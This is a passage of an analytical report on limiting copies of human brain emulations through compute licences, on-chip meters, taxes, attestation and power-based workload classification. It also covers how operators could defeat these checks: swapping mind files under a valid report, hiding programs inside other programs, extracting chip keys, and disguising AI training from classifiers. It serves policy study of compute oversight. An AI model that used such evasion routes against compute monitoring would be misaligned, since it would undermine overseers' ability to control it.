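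If one copy needs 625 chips to meet its memory requirements, hiding it would cost about $13 million a year at double today's prices, more than an ordinary lawyer running at human speed would earn. If a copy needs 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, the chips for the arithmetic alone would cost over $200 million. At those costs, commercial farms are unlikely, and the likely cheats are governments or people with motives other than money.

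A regulator could measure the incentive to run illegal copies by making copy permits tradable. The market price of a permit would roughly equal the extra profit from running one more lawful copy. A high price would mean that cheating had become attractive, and the regulator could respond by issuing more permits or spending more on enforcement. But issuing more permits would push wages down, which the cap is often meant to prevent. Stricter enforcement also has side effects. Astral Codex Ten, which defends chip regulation, acknowledges that bans can provoke dangerous evasion, citing cocaine prohibition, which led to drug cartels and police raids on homes.

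### Whether customers would expose a farm

A commercial farm has to sell its work, and doing so could expose it. In the partly comparable case of chip smuggling, journalists can find dealers because they advertise for customers, but Epoch AI notes that schemes inside a single company are harder to observe. It estimates that about 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through intermediaries.

Inspectors would learn little from the work, since a contract drafted by an illegal copy looks like any other, but they might learn more from a firm's accounts. If a firm with five human lawyers and no registered emulations billed for the work of 200, a tax inspector could reasonably ask how. The firm would probably answer that AI did the work. To check this, the inspector would need records of the firm's AI use, and a careful owner could rent enough AI to make the story believable. Keeping the farm small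 would be safer but less profitable. A competitor who suspected illegal copies would have a good reason to report the firm, as would an employee if the reward were large enough.

A farm that never sold its copies' work separately would avoid much of this scrutiny. An investment fund could use hidden copies to choose its trades, and a drug company could use them for research and sell only the drug. Someone who stole a mind to extract a secret would have no customers. A government could put copies to work on codebreaking or weapons design and threaten anyone who considered reporting it. Fines and tax inspections would not work against a government's farm, so other countries would have to rely on spies. IFP, a US think tank, already recommends that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI compute without the other side's cooperation.

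## Metering computation and licensing chips

Smuggled chips are valuable because they work as well in a hidden warehouse as in a licensed data centre. Compute licences are meant to prevent this by making each chip count its computation and stop, or slow down, once it has used up an allowance that a regulator has signed. The same count could also measure a lawful emulation company's computation, which might serve as the basis for a copy cap or a tax.

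### How a compute licence works

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, describes a simple form of chip licensing called offline licensing. Each licence is a small file that identifies one chip, includes a serial number and allows a set number of clock cycles, the ticks that time a processor's work. The regulator signs the file with a private key. The chip holds the matching public key, which can be used to check signatures but not to create them.

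When the chip starts up, it looks for an unused licence. It checks that the licence names this chip, that the serial number is higher than any it has accepted, and that the signature is genuine. It then records the serial number permanently, so that nobody can use the licence twice, and adds the cycles to its allowance. A counter runs down as the chip works, and when it reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence. Petrie's example grants 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last just under a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second.

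The chip can do all this offline because it already has everything it needs to check a signature. An operator could request licences by email and carry them into an isolated data centre on a memory stick. The countdown also avoids a weakness of remote off switches. Petrie (2025) points out in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a shielded chip in an unknown place. With a countdown, the regulator only has to stop issuing licences.

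A chip could also slow down instead of halting when its licensed allowance reaches zero. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) cites Intel's On Demand service, which remotely switches on features in processors that customers already own, as a commercial precedent for this kind of licensing.

An operator who expected a crackdown might stockpile licences. Petrie suggests that regulators could demand proof that a chip had used its old licences before issuing more. Licences could also expire. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) models a scheme in which the people affected by an AI agent decide each period whether it may continue, and approve it by signing a licence with a budget and an expiry date. Expiry dates work only if the chip has a clock that its owner cannot set back. Anyone who stole the regulator's private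 key could issue unlimited licences, but requiring several regulators to sign each licence would make that harder.

### Three designs for the meter

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to working and compares three designs for a meter on the chip.

The cheapest design uses performance counters that chips already have. Nvidia's H100 can measure its floating-point operations, memory accesses and power use, and a licence could cap any of these. But the counters exist for debugging, and firmware (the low-level software that runs a device) can access them. Ansari considers this the weakest design against someone determined to cheat. Petrie's offline licensing also relies on firmware. The H100 appears to have the necessary security features, including a check that the manufacturer signed the firmware, but an attacker with physical access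 to the chip might defeat that check by disturbing the voltage at the right moment.

Petrie's 2025 design spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block has its own allowance and does a small job the chip needs to work, such as adding numbers or routing data. To renew its allowance, a block generates a random number and accepts only a licence signed for that number. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would add 400 million to the H100's 80 billion, or 0.5 percent. Ansari doubts that 40,000 is enough once designers add protection against voltage attacks and attempts to read secrets from power use.

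The third design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a small second processor that all data going in or out must pass through. This guarantee processor can enforce more complicated rules than a countdown, and changing those rules could require approval from several governments. However, an attacker only has to break through one enclosure to defeat the whole meter.

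FlexHEG can also add up work across many chips. If one chip performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back, a simple running total would reach 5,000 because it would count the first 2,000 twice. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, avoid this by attaching a separate count for each chip to the data. Limits on AI training need this method because they depend on how much computation went into one model. A copy cap could use a plain sum over all licensed chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues worry that a developer could evade a limit by splitting a large job into pieces that each stay under it, but a plain sum would prevent this because every piece would count toward the total.

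| Design | Estimated overhead | Estimated time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing counters and firmware | Little or no new hardware | 3 to 6 months to develop the firmware | Firmware and physical attacks |
| Security blocks | About 0.5 percent of the chip's area | 18 months to 4 years to develop, then 4 years to spread | Each block is small and exposed |
| Guarantee processor in an enclosure | About 3 percent of the chip's computing power to encrypt fast links between chips, or 11 percent for all memory traffic | 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace older chips at the frontier, or 2 to 4 years if retrofitting is easy | One enclosure to defeat |

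Ansari rates cloud billing records, site power meters, inspections and export controls as deployable now, and on-chip metering, off switches and flexHEG as still needing research and development. Ansari classes multi-party signing, in which several parties must sign before a computation can start, as speculative. Ansari favours existing counters for domestic rules, where companies mostly cooperate, and sealed enclosures for international agreements.

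Ansari reported in April 2026, citing an earlier assessment, that on-chip mechanisms had no functional prototypes. There had been some partial steps. In 2024, Petrie and colleagues were building a flexHEG demonstration from off-the-shelf parts for under $5,000 a unit. Petrie and Aarne also mention a prototype that measures power use from outside the chip. In July 2026, *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, by Ma, Forzani and colleagues, showed how to slow a chip on command by restricting its fast internal memory. The method needs fewer than about 10,000 extra storage circuits and cuts performance by up to 80 percent, but it was tested only in a simulator of an older Nvidia chip.

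These delays are a serious objection to using meters against dangerous AI in the next few years. They matter less for human emulation, which is probably decades away. If a manufacturer started work today, flexHEG would be in most frontier AI chips by late 2034, even on the longest estimate. The harder problem may be persuading manufacturers to add meters, and governments to require them, long before there are any emulations to protect.

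### Turning an allowance into a copy cap

The earlier formula for the number of copies used a rate of computation. A licence grants a total, so the regulator also has to choose a period. If *A* is the allowance in operations, *c* the operations per second that one mind needs at human speed, and *T* the period in seconds, the allowance supports an average of

*A* / (*c* × *T*)

human-speed copies. Suppose a regulator wants to allow 100 copies for 30 days, or 2.6 million seconds. At the low estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per mind, they need

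100 × 10¹⁵ × 2.6 × 10⁶ = 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP

If emulations can use 10 percent of an H100-class chip's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, as assumed earlier, the copies need 1,000 chips running all month, ignoring memory limits. Petrie's meter counts clock cycles, and each chip would run about 4.4 × 10¹⁵ cycles in that month, requiring between four and five of the example licences. At 10¹⁸ FLOP/s per mind, reaching the same cap would take a million chips.

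The result is only as good as the assumptions behind it.

| Change | What the same allowance supports |
|---|---|
| None | 100 copies at human speed |
| The program uses 1 percent of the chips' peak speed | 10 copies |
| New software needs a tenth of the computation | 1,000 copies |
| The copies run at ten times human speed | 10 copies |
| Other programs take 90 percent of the chips' time | 10 copies |
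| The operator spreads the allowance over 10,000 chips and uses it in three days | 1,000 copies for three days |

The 1 percent case arises because a cycle counter keeps running while the chip waits for data, and a chip running a brain simulation spends most of its time waiting. If the regulator issued extra cycles to make up for this, an operator who found a way to reduce the waiting could run extra copies. Counting floating-point operations would avoid that problem but would miss the memory lookups that make up much of an emulation's work, so the meter should probably count both.

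Better software is harder to deal with. An operator who kept a more efficient program secret could run more copies than others on the same quota. If the program became public and the regulator cut the quota tenfold to match, a company still using the old program would have to stop 90 of its 100 copies.

The case in the last row of the table is a problem for elections, since the extra copies might exist only on polling day. Petrie and Aarne raise a related concern that an operator could secretly leave chips unused to save up cycles. Licences that expired daily would prevent most of this, but they would require more paperwork and create more chances for a licence to arrive late.

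When a chip runs emulations alongside other work, its usage has to be divided among them. Cloud companies already bill customers for shared chips, and *Beyond Training* (2026) rates their counts of tokens, the pieces of text that language models process, as ready for regulators to use. An emulation does not produce tokens, so its host would need another unit. Measurement inside the chip is less settled. *Who Pays for the KV Cache?* (2026) compares several reasonable ways of dividing the cost of a shared processor and finds that they disagree, with no way to tell which is correct. It recommends listing idle time separately instead of including it in a user's share.

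*Token-as-a-Utility* (2026) proposes two meters for each request. One counts tokens where the request enters the system, and the other records how long the request occupies the chip. The token counts have to match exactly. A similar cross-check could catch mistakes in an emulation company's records, but it would be less useful against fraud if the company controlled both meters. A regulator would also need separate proof of which program had used the allowance.

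Even a perfect meter would measure thinking time, not the number of people thinking. The allowance in the example covers 3,000 days of thought, whether a hundred copies share it or one very fast copy uses it. Such an allowance could therefore limit the total supply of labour, but not the number of voters or welfare claimants. The meter would also be almost useless for detecting abuse of a single copy, because an hour of one mind's experience is one part in 72,000 of the monthly allowance, far smaller than any plausible error in the estimate of *c*.

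### Taxing copies instead of forbidding them

Hanson argued in 1994 that if voters demanded action, politicians should tax uploads and their copies and give the money to people who would otherwise lose out. Total wealth would then grow more slowly than without the tax, but faster than if the government banned uploads.

Under Hanson's wage condition, copying stops when the wage falls to the sum of a copy's minimum income and its hardware cost. A yearly tax on each copy would raise that floor by the amount of the tax. With the earlier illustrative figures of $2,000 for income and $10,000 for hardware, a $48,000 tax would hold the wage at $60,000. A cap on the number of copies could produce the same wage. The incentive to cheat would also be the same, because an illegal copy would gain its operator $48,000 a year under either policy. Unlike a cap, a tax raises government revenue and lets the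 number of copies adjust if demand changes.

The tax could be charged on metered computation. If the regulator sold licences at a price that included the tax, operators would pay before running their chips, and an operator who stopped paying would run out of allowance. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a human-speed copy performs about 3.2 × 10²² operations a year, so the tax would be roughly $1.50 per 10¹⁸ operations. Ten copies at human speed would owe the same as one at ten times human speed, which is reasonable if the purpose is to compensate displaced workers. Metering errors would also do less harm under a tax than under a cap. A 10 percent undercount would lose about 10 percent of the tax revenue, but under a cap it would put a company running its full metered quota over the legal limit.

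The tax would have to apply only to emulations, because taxing all computation would be very expensive for businesses that had nothing to do with them. An H100-class chip doing ordinary AI work at 40 percent of its peak speed would owe about $19,000 a year at this rate, well above the roughly $11,000 it costs to own and run. But exempting other computation would give emulation companies a strong reason to describe their work as something else.

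Hanson also saw problems with fairness. Most copies would live on very little, so counted per copy, the tax would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich. In the simple wage condition, a working copy gets its minimum income with or without the tax, so the tax instead burdens customers and the copies that are never made. Whether copies that never exist should count is disputed. Hanson also warned that especially heavy taxes on uploads might encourage them to revolt, and the example's tax of 80 percent of the wage seems heavy.

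Hanson and the bioethicist James Hughes debated these issues online in 2006. Hughes favoured redistribution from rich to poor and thought limits on upload reproduction would make perfect sense, because possible future people have no rights. Hanson leaned towards counting possible people, and thought that preventing vast numbers of lives worth living must count against a policy. He also argued that the incentive to evade rules grows as they push wages further from the unregulated level, and found it hard to imagine regulation raising upload wages more than tenfold. The $60,000 wage in the example is five times the unregulated level, so it is within that limit, but maintaining it would probably take a lot of enforcement.

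Hughes suggested a labour law requiring uploads to spend at least 30 percent of their processor cycles on unpaid personal enrichment. A meter could show that a copy had received these cycles, but not that its employer had let it choose what to think about.

### When a licence runs out in mid-thought

A licence might run out because the operator broke the law, a network failed or somebody sent a form late. An AI training run can usually restart from its last saved state with little harm beyond lost time. What the chip does when the licence runs out matters more for an emulation.

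An abrupt stop is the simplest option to build. If the chips then lose power, their fast memory is erased, and the copy loses everything since its last backup. With a backup every five minutes, which Hanson expects emulations to be able to afford, the loss is small. Hanson suggests that some emulations would see losing the time since their last backup as little worse than forgetting a party where they drank too much. Others would see it as death. Without any backup, the copy would lose everything it had experienced since it began running.

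Each of Petrie's security blocks has its own counter, and the counters might not all reach zero together because some parts of a chip work harder than others. Parts of the chip could fail while the rest kept going, and the emulation might run with errors before it stopped. A chip for emulations would need to halt cleanly. FlexHEG's enclosure would wipe its secrets and permanently disable the chip if it detected tampering. A false alarm could destroy a running copy's current state, so its host would need a recent backup outside the enclosure.

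Slowing the emulation would preserve its memories and let it keep thinking. Ansari describes a proposal from the research organisation RAND in which an expired licence cuts a chip to 1 percent of its normal performance. At that speed, a copy would experience about 14 minutes for each day outside. It could still ask for help, though a short conversation would take days. The slowdown would also leave a loophole, because 1,000 unlicensed chips could together do as much work as ten licensed ones, enough arithmetic to run one copy at human speed at the low estimate.

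Ma and colleagues' method allows finer control, and a chip would settle at its new speed within about 50 millionths of a second. The effect depends on the program. In their simulations, delaying access to one level of memory slowed AI text generation by 80 percent but barely affected the reading of a prompt. An emulation would probably slow down too, since it spends so much time waiting for memory, but this is untested. All the chips running one mind would also have to slow down together. If only some did, the others would have to wait for them or carry on with late signals from part of the brain.

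Petrie and Aarne discuss a guaranteed minimum performance that no later update could remove. For emulations, this could act as a right to keep running, though slowly. The minimum would be hard to choose, because a high one would weaken the copy cap and a very low one would be little better for an emulation than being stopped.

Saving the emulation's state before stopping it looks like the best default. If each H100 could write its 80 gigabytes of fast memory to disk at 5 gigabytes a second, saving would take 16 seconds. The number of chips wouldn't affect this time, because they could all write at once. A reserve of one minute would use only about 0.01 percent of a 10¹⁵-cycle licence. The chip would have to keep its memory and data connections working after the emulation stopped, which could conflict with Petrie's idea of using security blocks to route data. The person would then be a mind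 file until a new licence arrived, and on waking would notice the gap only from changes in the world.

A host could reduce interruptions by keeping a spare licence on each chip, and Petrie recommends licences that last for days to allow time to repair a broken connection. A regulator could require chips to warn the host and the emulation well before a licence runs out, and to save the emulation before stopping. If a stolen emulation were running on smuggled chips, the abuse would stop when the last licence ran out, but the captor would still have the mind file and could restart it on any chip without a meter.

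## Attestation of the program a chip runs

A meter can count a chip's operations, but it cannot show whether an emulation, a weather forecast or an AI system used them. Attestation could provide that information. The chip signs a statement identifying itself and the software loaded on it, and a remote verifier checks the signature.

### How attestation works

Attestation relies on hashes, which are short numbers that a standard procedure computes from files. Changing one bit of a file changes its hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. A verifier who knows the right hash can therefore confirm which program a machine loaded without seeing the program.

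*RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets out a general attestation design for the Internet Engineering Task Force. In its example, a computer starts from code in read-only memory. This code hashes the bootloader, the small program that starts the operating system, before handing over control. The bootloader hashes the core of the operating system, which can then hash the application. Each layer records the next layer's hash before running it, so a corrupted layer cannot erase the evidence of its corruption. Nothing checks the bottom layer, called the root of trust, so the verifier has to trust it.

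Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, traced the process on Nvidia's H100:

1. During manufacturing, Nvidia burns a unique secret key into the chip and certifies the matching public key.
2. When the chip starts, it combines this secret with hashes of its firmware to produce a second key for signing reports.
3. The verifier follows the certificates back to Nvidia and checks that Nvidia has not revoked any of them.
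4. The chip sends a signed report containing 64 records, each with a hash of a component such as firmware or configuration.
5. The verifier compares the hashes with a list of approved values that Nvidia publishes. One mismatch is enough to fail the chip.

The verifier can stop an operator from reusing an old report by sending a random number that the chip must include in the report it signs. This proves that the chip signed the report after receiving the number. However, the hashes in the report may describe software that the machine loaded weeks earlier.

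*Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the industry standards body Trusted Computing Group, points out that attestation does nothing for security if the verifier merely files the results. Under a copy cap, the regulator could act on the results by refusing to issue the next compute licence. Baker and colleagues similarly suggest making chips slow down unless their signed records show that they have followed the rules.

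False alarms would then matter a great deal. If an emulation ran on 274 chips, and each chip had a 0.01 percent chance of wrongly failing its daily check, the emulation would face a false alarm about every five weeks. A regulator would need to allow time for a second check before anyone stopped a person's mind.

### What current AI chips offer

Chips usually combine attestation with a trusted execution environment, an area that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how the hardware encrypts the memory, detects tampering and signs a record of the software loaded at the start. Even the machine's operator should be unable to read or alter what runs inside. This would protect an emulation from curious staff, but it could also hide mistreatment from an inspector.

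Nvidia has offered such an environment since the H100. Its graphics chips report only on their own firmware and settings, so the verifier needs a second report from the main processor, which covers the software that controls the graphics chips. Asad and Grunseid measured how much the environment slows a server with eight of Nvidia's newer B200 chips. Well-configured AI systems lost about 1 to 3 percent of their speed when answering users and 10 to 13 percent in training, where the chips exchange much more data that needs encrypting. An emulation's chips would exchange spikes constantly, so the slowdown would probably be closer to the training figure or above it. The study assumed that the environment was secure.

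A B200 has 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so even an emulation at the low estimate of 50 terabytes would fill 274 of these chips, or 35 servers. The verifier would need a report from every chip and some assurance about the links between them. NVIDIA says its Vera Rubin NVL72 system extends the protection across a rack of 72 graphics chips, which VentureBeat describes as a first, but an emulation would probably still need more than one rack.

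Confidential mode disables Nvidia's usual profiling tools because they could leak protected data, so a meter based on the chip's performance counters might need special access. Attestation of this kind also requires data-centre hardware. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes that such attestation does not help someone renting a consumer Blackwell card and does not show where a machine is.

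### The same report for a different mind

Suppose a company has a licence to run one copy of a lawyer called Ana. It loads an approved emulator, which is a program that can run any compatible mind file, and then loads Ana's file as data. The chips send a valid report containing the emulator's hash.

The company now replaces Ana's file with that of another lawyer, Ben. The emulator has not changed, so the report is still valid. It also stays valid if the company starts a second copy of Ana. The regulator has proof that the company is running an approved emulator, but does not know whose emulations are running on it or how many.

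AI companies have the same problem, because one program can run many models. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system that hashes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, once at start-up. The hardware then signs the hash together with the verifier's random number. An emulator could do the same with a mind file. If each chip hashed its own 183 gigabytes at 2 gigabytes a second, hashing the whole mind would take about a minute and a half.

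One hash is enough to identify an AI model because its weights normally stay fixed while it answers questions, but Ana's mind changes as soon as she starts thinking. By evening her saved state has a hash the regulator has never seen, so the regulator can't tell from the hash whether the state belongs to Ana after a day's work or to somebody else.

The regulator therefore needs Ana's lineage, a signed record that links each saved state to the one before it. *Atlas* (2025), a system for tracking the history of AI models, proposes similar records for cases where a hash check fails, such as after further training. If the records for two different states both list Monday's state as the parent, someone has either made a copy or restored a backup. The host might have a good reason, such as a power failure, and should have to explain it. But restoring an old state can also be abuse, since a captor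 could question Ana repeatedly without her remembering the earlier attempts.

The last missing item is the number of active sessions, which some existing hardware cannot report. Briongos and Soriente (2023) explain in *No Forking Way* that Intel's SGX, an early trusted environment, cannot distinguish between two protected programs with the same code on one machine. An operator can start as many copies as the machine has room for.

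*On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution* (Wilde, Briongos and colleagues, 2026) describes Keyfort, a prototype that limits how many copies of a protected program can run at once. It is designed for chips in cars and connected devices. Keyfort refuses to start a program if *N* or more identical ones are already active. The default for *N* is one, and the signed report includes the number. Keyfort also keeps counters that only go up, so a program can detect that someone has restored an old state. When a program moves to another device, Keyfort disables the original before activating the new one. Moving up to 16 kilobytes of data interrupted service for 0.7 seconds, but a 50-terabyte mind is about three billion times larger.

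Keyfort counts programs, but one emulator could run 50 minds at once, so the emulator itself would have to count its sessions and put the number in the signed report. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) explains that trusted environments commonly allow this. The verifier can believe the number only if an audit has confirmed that this version of the emulator counts correctly.

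The table shows what a verifier could notice as the report covers more.

| What the report covers | Ben replaces Ana | Ana restarts from an old backup | Second Ana on the same machine | Second Ana on another machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emulator only | No | No | No | No |
| Also the initial state | Yes | No | No | No |
| Also the lineage | Yes | Yes | Later, if both copies save to the same record | Later, if both machines use the same record |
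| Also the number of sessions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not from this number alone |

The bottom right cell is the most serious gap, because a thousand machines could each accurately report one session of Ana. One remedy is to encrypt her file and have an independent body hold the key. Birkholz and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for AI models, in which the owner releases a key only after the machine passes attestation. The key holder could refuse to release the key to a second machine until the first had shut Ana down. This remedy would fail if the company already had an unencrypted copy of her file.

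### What a valid report leaves out

Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, considers an operator who sets up a compliant environment and then a second one on the same machine that breaks the rules. The first environment cannot detect the second, so its report remains valid but incomplete. In a data centre with 10,000 H100-class chips, diverting 1 percent of the capacity would provide enough arithmetic for ten copies at the low estimate, though not enough fast memory for even one. Attestation therefore has to account for the whole chip. Gloria Z suggests surprise tests that a chip can pass in time only if its fast memory contains the declared data. These tests might work well against hidden emulations because emulations need so much memory.

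Hashes also commonly omit settings. Gloria Z describes an audit of WhatsApp's private AI system in which the security firm Trail of Bits stressed that hashes must cover settings as well as code. If an emulator had a speed setting that the hash did not cover, the chip would produce the same report whether it ran Ana at normal speed or at ten times normal speed.

Software can also go wrong after the machine has hashed it. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called EVOLVE that addresses this. A program's writes to memory, except those to temporary local variables, go through a small monitor, as does any jump whose destination is not fixed in advance. If another part of the software interferes with the result, the monitor marks the run as invalid. The final report ties the run's validity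 to hashes of the input and output. With EVOLVE, requests took on average 1.07 times as long for decision trees and 2.13 times as long for small neural networks. A 2.13-fold slowdown would more than double the hardware needed for each emulation, and the slowdown could be even greater because emulations spend so much of their time moving data.

### Programs that run other programs

Programs that run other programs pose the same problem as Ana's emulator. A web browser runs the code in web pages, and a Python interpreter runs whatever script the user gives it. The hash of the outer program doesn't identify the inner one, so the machine has to hash both.

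AI software is an especially convenient outer program because it already runs networks much like simple brain models, which consist of units joined by connections of different strengths. An operator could probably rewrite an emulation in that form and load it as an AI model. The report would show a popular AI program, and the model file would look like billions of ordinary numbers.

A regulator cannot have a tool that inspects any program and always decides correctly whether it would ever run an emulation. A program could, for example, search for a counterexample to an unsettled conjecture about whole numbers and start an emulation only if it finds one. To classify this program correctly, the tool would have to settle the conjecture. Any other program could likewise be set to start an emulation only when it finishes, so a tool that was always right could tell whether any given program ever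 stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this.

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Rice published a more general result, now known as Rice's theorem. If a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has it. The theorem concerns the outputs a program gives for its inputs, whereas an emulation also has to reproduce the brain's internal causes. The conjecture example covers that case as well.

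The theorem rules out a perfect test for all programs, but a regulator could still use a test that clears most ordinary software and rejects any program it cannot analyze. Some harmless programs would fail, and their owners would have to rewrite them or ask for a human review.

### The cost of approved lists

The stricter remedy is to let chips run only programs on an approved list, as game consoles do. The regulator then no longer has to recognise every emulator, because unknown programs do not run. But the list must also cover scripts and AI models, or an approved program could run an unapproved one.

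This would be very expensive for general computing. If 1,000 data centres each submitted ten new or updated programs a week, and each review took 40 hours, the 520,000 reviews a year would require more than 10,000 full-time reviewers. AI could do much of the work, but companies would still have to wait for approval before fixing a bug, and researchers often change their code many times a day.

The Trusted Computing Group accepts that nobody can audit every piece of software. It proposes that a vendor undergo one audit that all its customers can rely on, and that companies publish the programs they deploy in a permanent public record. This would suit an operating system or a standard emulator, but it would be much less suitable for a bank's trading software or a laboratory's unpublished AI model.

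A size limit could reduce the burden. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses hardware that limits how many AI chips can work closely together. If a mind needs 274 chips, unapproved programs could be allowed to run on groups of up to 100. This limit, like the size threshold for data centres, would have to fall as emulation software became more efficient.

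An approved list of programs makes the most sense for companies licensed to host emulations. They need only a few programs, and the emulations they host have a strong interest in the software being safe. Extending the list to every AI chip would make it much harder to run an emulation secretly on registered hardware, but many businesses that have nothing to do with emulations would have to pay to comply.

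### Tampering and inspection

Attestation depends on the chip's key staying secret and on the company that issued it being trustworthy. Gloria Z points out that anyone able to certify keys for a manufacturer could produce valid reports without a real chip. A Chinese regulator would have little reason to trust keys issued only by Nvidia, and the same goes for an American regulator and Huawei. Requiring keys from several parties would help, as would publishing the designs of the security components, which projects such as OpenTitan already do.

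An even more basic problem is that an operator suspected of breaking a copy cap may own the building that houses the chips, and so have physical access to them. Commercial trusted environments mainly protect customers from a cloud company's software and staff, and Gu and colleagues note that Nvidia's threat model excludes sophisticated physical attacks. Researchers with physical access have defeated some of these environments. Anderson (2020), in *Advanced Cryptographic Engineering*, also warns that on Intel's SGX as it then worked, extracting one processor's master key would undermine attestation for every processor in the same group.

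Better chips would help, but O'Gara and colleagues list strong protection against tampering as an unsolved problem. Hardware flaws are usually permanent, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion.

As a practical response to tampering, Baker and colleagues propose sealed enclosures that show whether anyone has opened them, backed by random inspections and cameras like those a chip registry would use. An operator can pause a running copy before inspectors arrive, but the inspectors can still find a broken seal.

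Suppose a site has 10,000 chips in separate enclosures, and its owner has opened ten of them, which gives enough arithmetic capacity to run one copy at the low estimate. Inspectors who check 300 enclosures at random have about a 26 percent chance of finding at least one that has been opened. If they check a new random sample every month, the chance over a year rises to about 97 percent. If memory requirements force the owner to open 625 enclosures, inspectors are almost certain to find one on the first visit.

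Stealing a key might require opening only one enclosure, and the same monthly visits would then have about a 31 percent chance of finding the opened enclosure within a year. Chip designers can limit the damage by giving each chip its own key, as Nvidia does, so that one theft compromises only one chip. The regulator could also look for keys being used in two places and revoke them.

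## Recognising an emulation from power and telemetry

A verifier can't rely on signed software reports if the operator has extracted a chip's key or left a machine out of the declaration. In workload classification, the verifier instead measures side effects of computation, such as power draw, to infer what kind of program is running. Researchers tested this method in several experiments in 2026, but only for detecting AI training. The results give some indication of whether a regulator could recognise an emulation the same way.

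### How a classifier guesses the program

Programs differ in how they use a chip. To train an AI model, chips process a batch of data, calculate how the model's weights should change, exchange results with one another and update the weights, then start again. Running a finished model to answer users, called inference, needs only the first step, so training takes about three times as much energy for the same amount of text.

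*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) lists the signals available to cloud companies. Billing records show how many chips a customer rents and for how long. Power readings and network traffic show how the machines work together, and counters on each machine show how busy its processors and memory are. According to the paper, large-scale training would likely involve tens of thousands of chips under a fairly constant load, with regular traffic between them and little to the internet.

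To build a classifier, researchers run known programs and record these signals. They cut the recordings into short windows and summarise each one by its average, its variability and how regularly it repeats. A learning algorithm then finds which combinations of these measures are typical of each kind of program. Most of the studies below use a random forest, a large collection of decision trees that vote on the answer. The verifier chooses how many votes trigger an alarm. A lower threshold catches more cases but raises more false alarms.

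A single measurement is rarely enough to identify a workload. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested 286 ways of running AI models without training them. In 101 of these, the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic fell within the range typical of training, so their classifier also had to use changes over time.

### The experiments so far

An often-quoted accuracy of 95 percent comes from older work on an MIT computing cluster. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) released recordings of 3,430 labelled jobs, with seven measurements from each graphics processor. Its best method identified, with 93 percent accuracy, which of 26 types of neural network was running. *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques* (Weiss, McDonald and colleagues, 2022) reports over 95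 percent accuracy from summarising each whole recording instead of a short sample.

Ansari cites this result as the accuracy of identifying AI training. But every job in the data was deep learning, so the experiment did not test whether the classifier could tell AI from other workloads. The researchers also seem to have split the data by chip rather than by job. If so, recordings of the same job could appear in both the training and test data, which would have made the task easier.

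Rahman and Tajdari's study, published in June 2026, covered a much wider range of work. They ran 93 training workloads, 40 inference workloads and 19 others, including scientific simulations, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering, on nine models of Nvidia chip ranging from a laptop processor to the B200. Once a second, they read nine built-in counters for measures such as power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. Using 30-second windows of these readings, a classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2 percent accuracy, and it wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of the windows without training as training. It was also more than 99 percent accurate on chip models that were not in its training data.

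The classifier did less well when the researchers disguised training in ways that were new to it. The detection rate stayed above 90 percent for most disguises but fell to between 43 and 87 percent for the hardest. Training was much harder to hide on several chips at once than on one. All these results assume that the counter readings have not been falsified. Ensuring this would require protected hardware, because the operator's own software normally reads the counters.

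For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (September 2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200. They recorded 930 five-second traces, sampled about ten million times a second, from 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for language models it had not been trained on. The most recognisable part of training was the weight update, when the chip mostly waits for memory and its current becomes quieter. The researchers also tested four ways of disguising training. The classifier detected at least 99 percent of training under three of them and 48 to 88 percent under the fourth, until a special rule raised the latter to at least 98 percent.

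A probe on every chip would be expensive, so a regulator might prefer one meter for a whole building. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested this on simulated power readings in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. A large training run alternates between computing and communicating about once a second, and their method tracks this rhythm even when it drifts. With five minutes of readings and a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, it detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs. The best disguise hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute readings, but a day of monitoring caught at least 87 percent of runs disguised this way.

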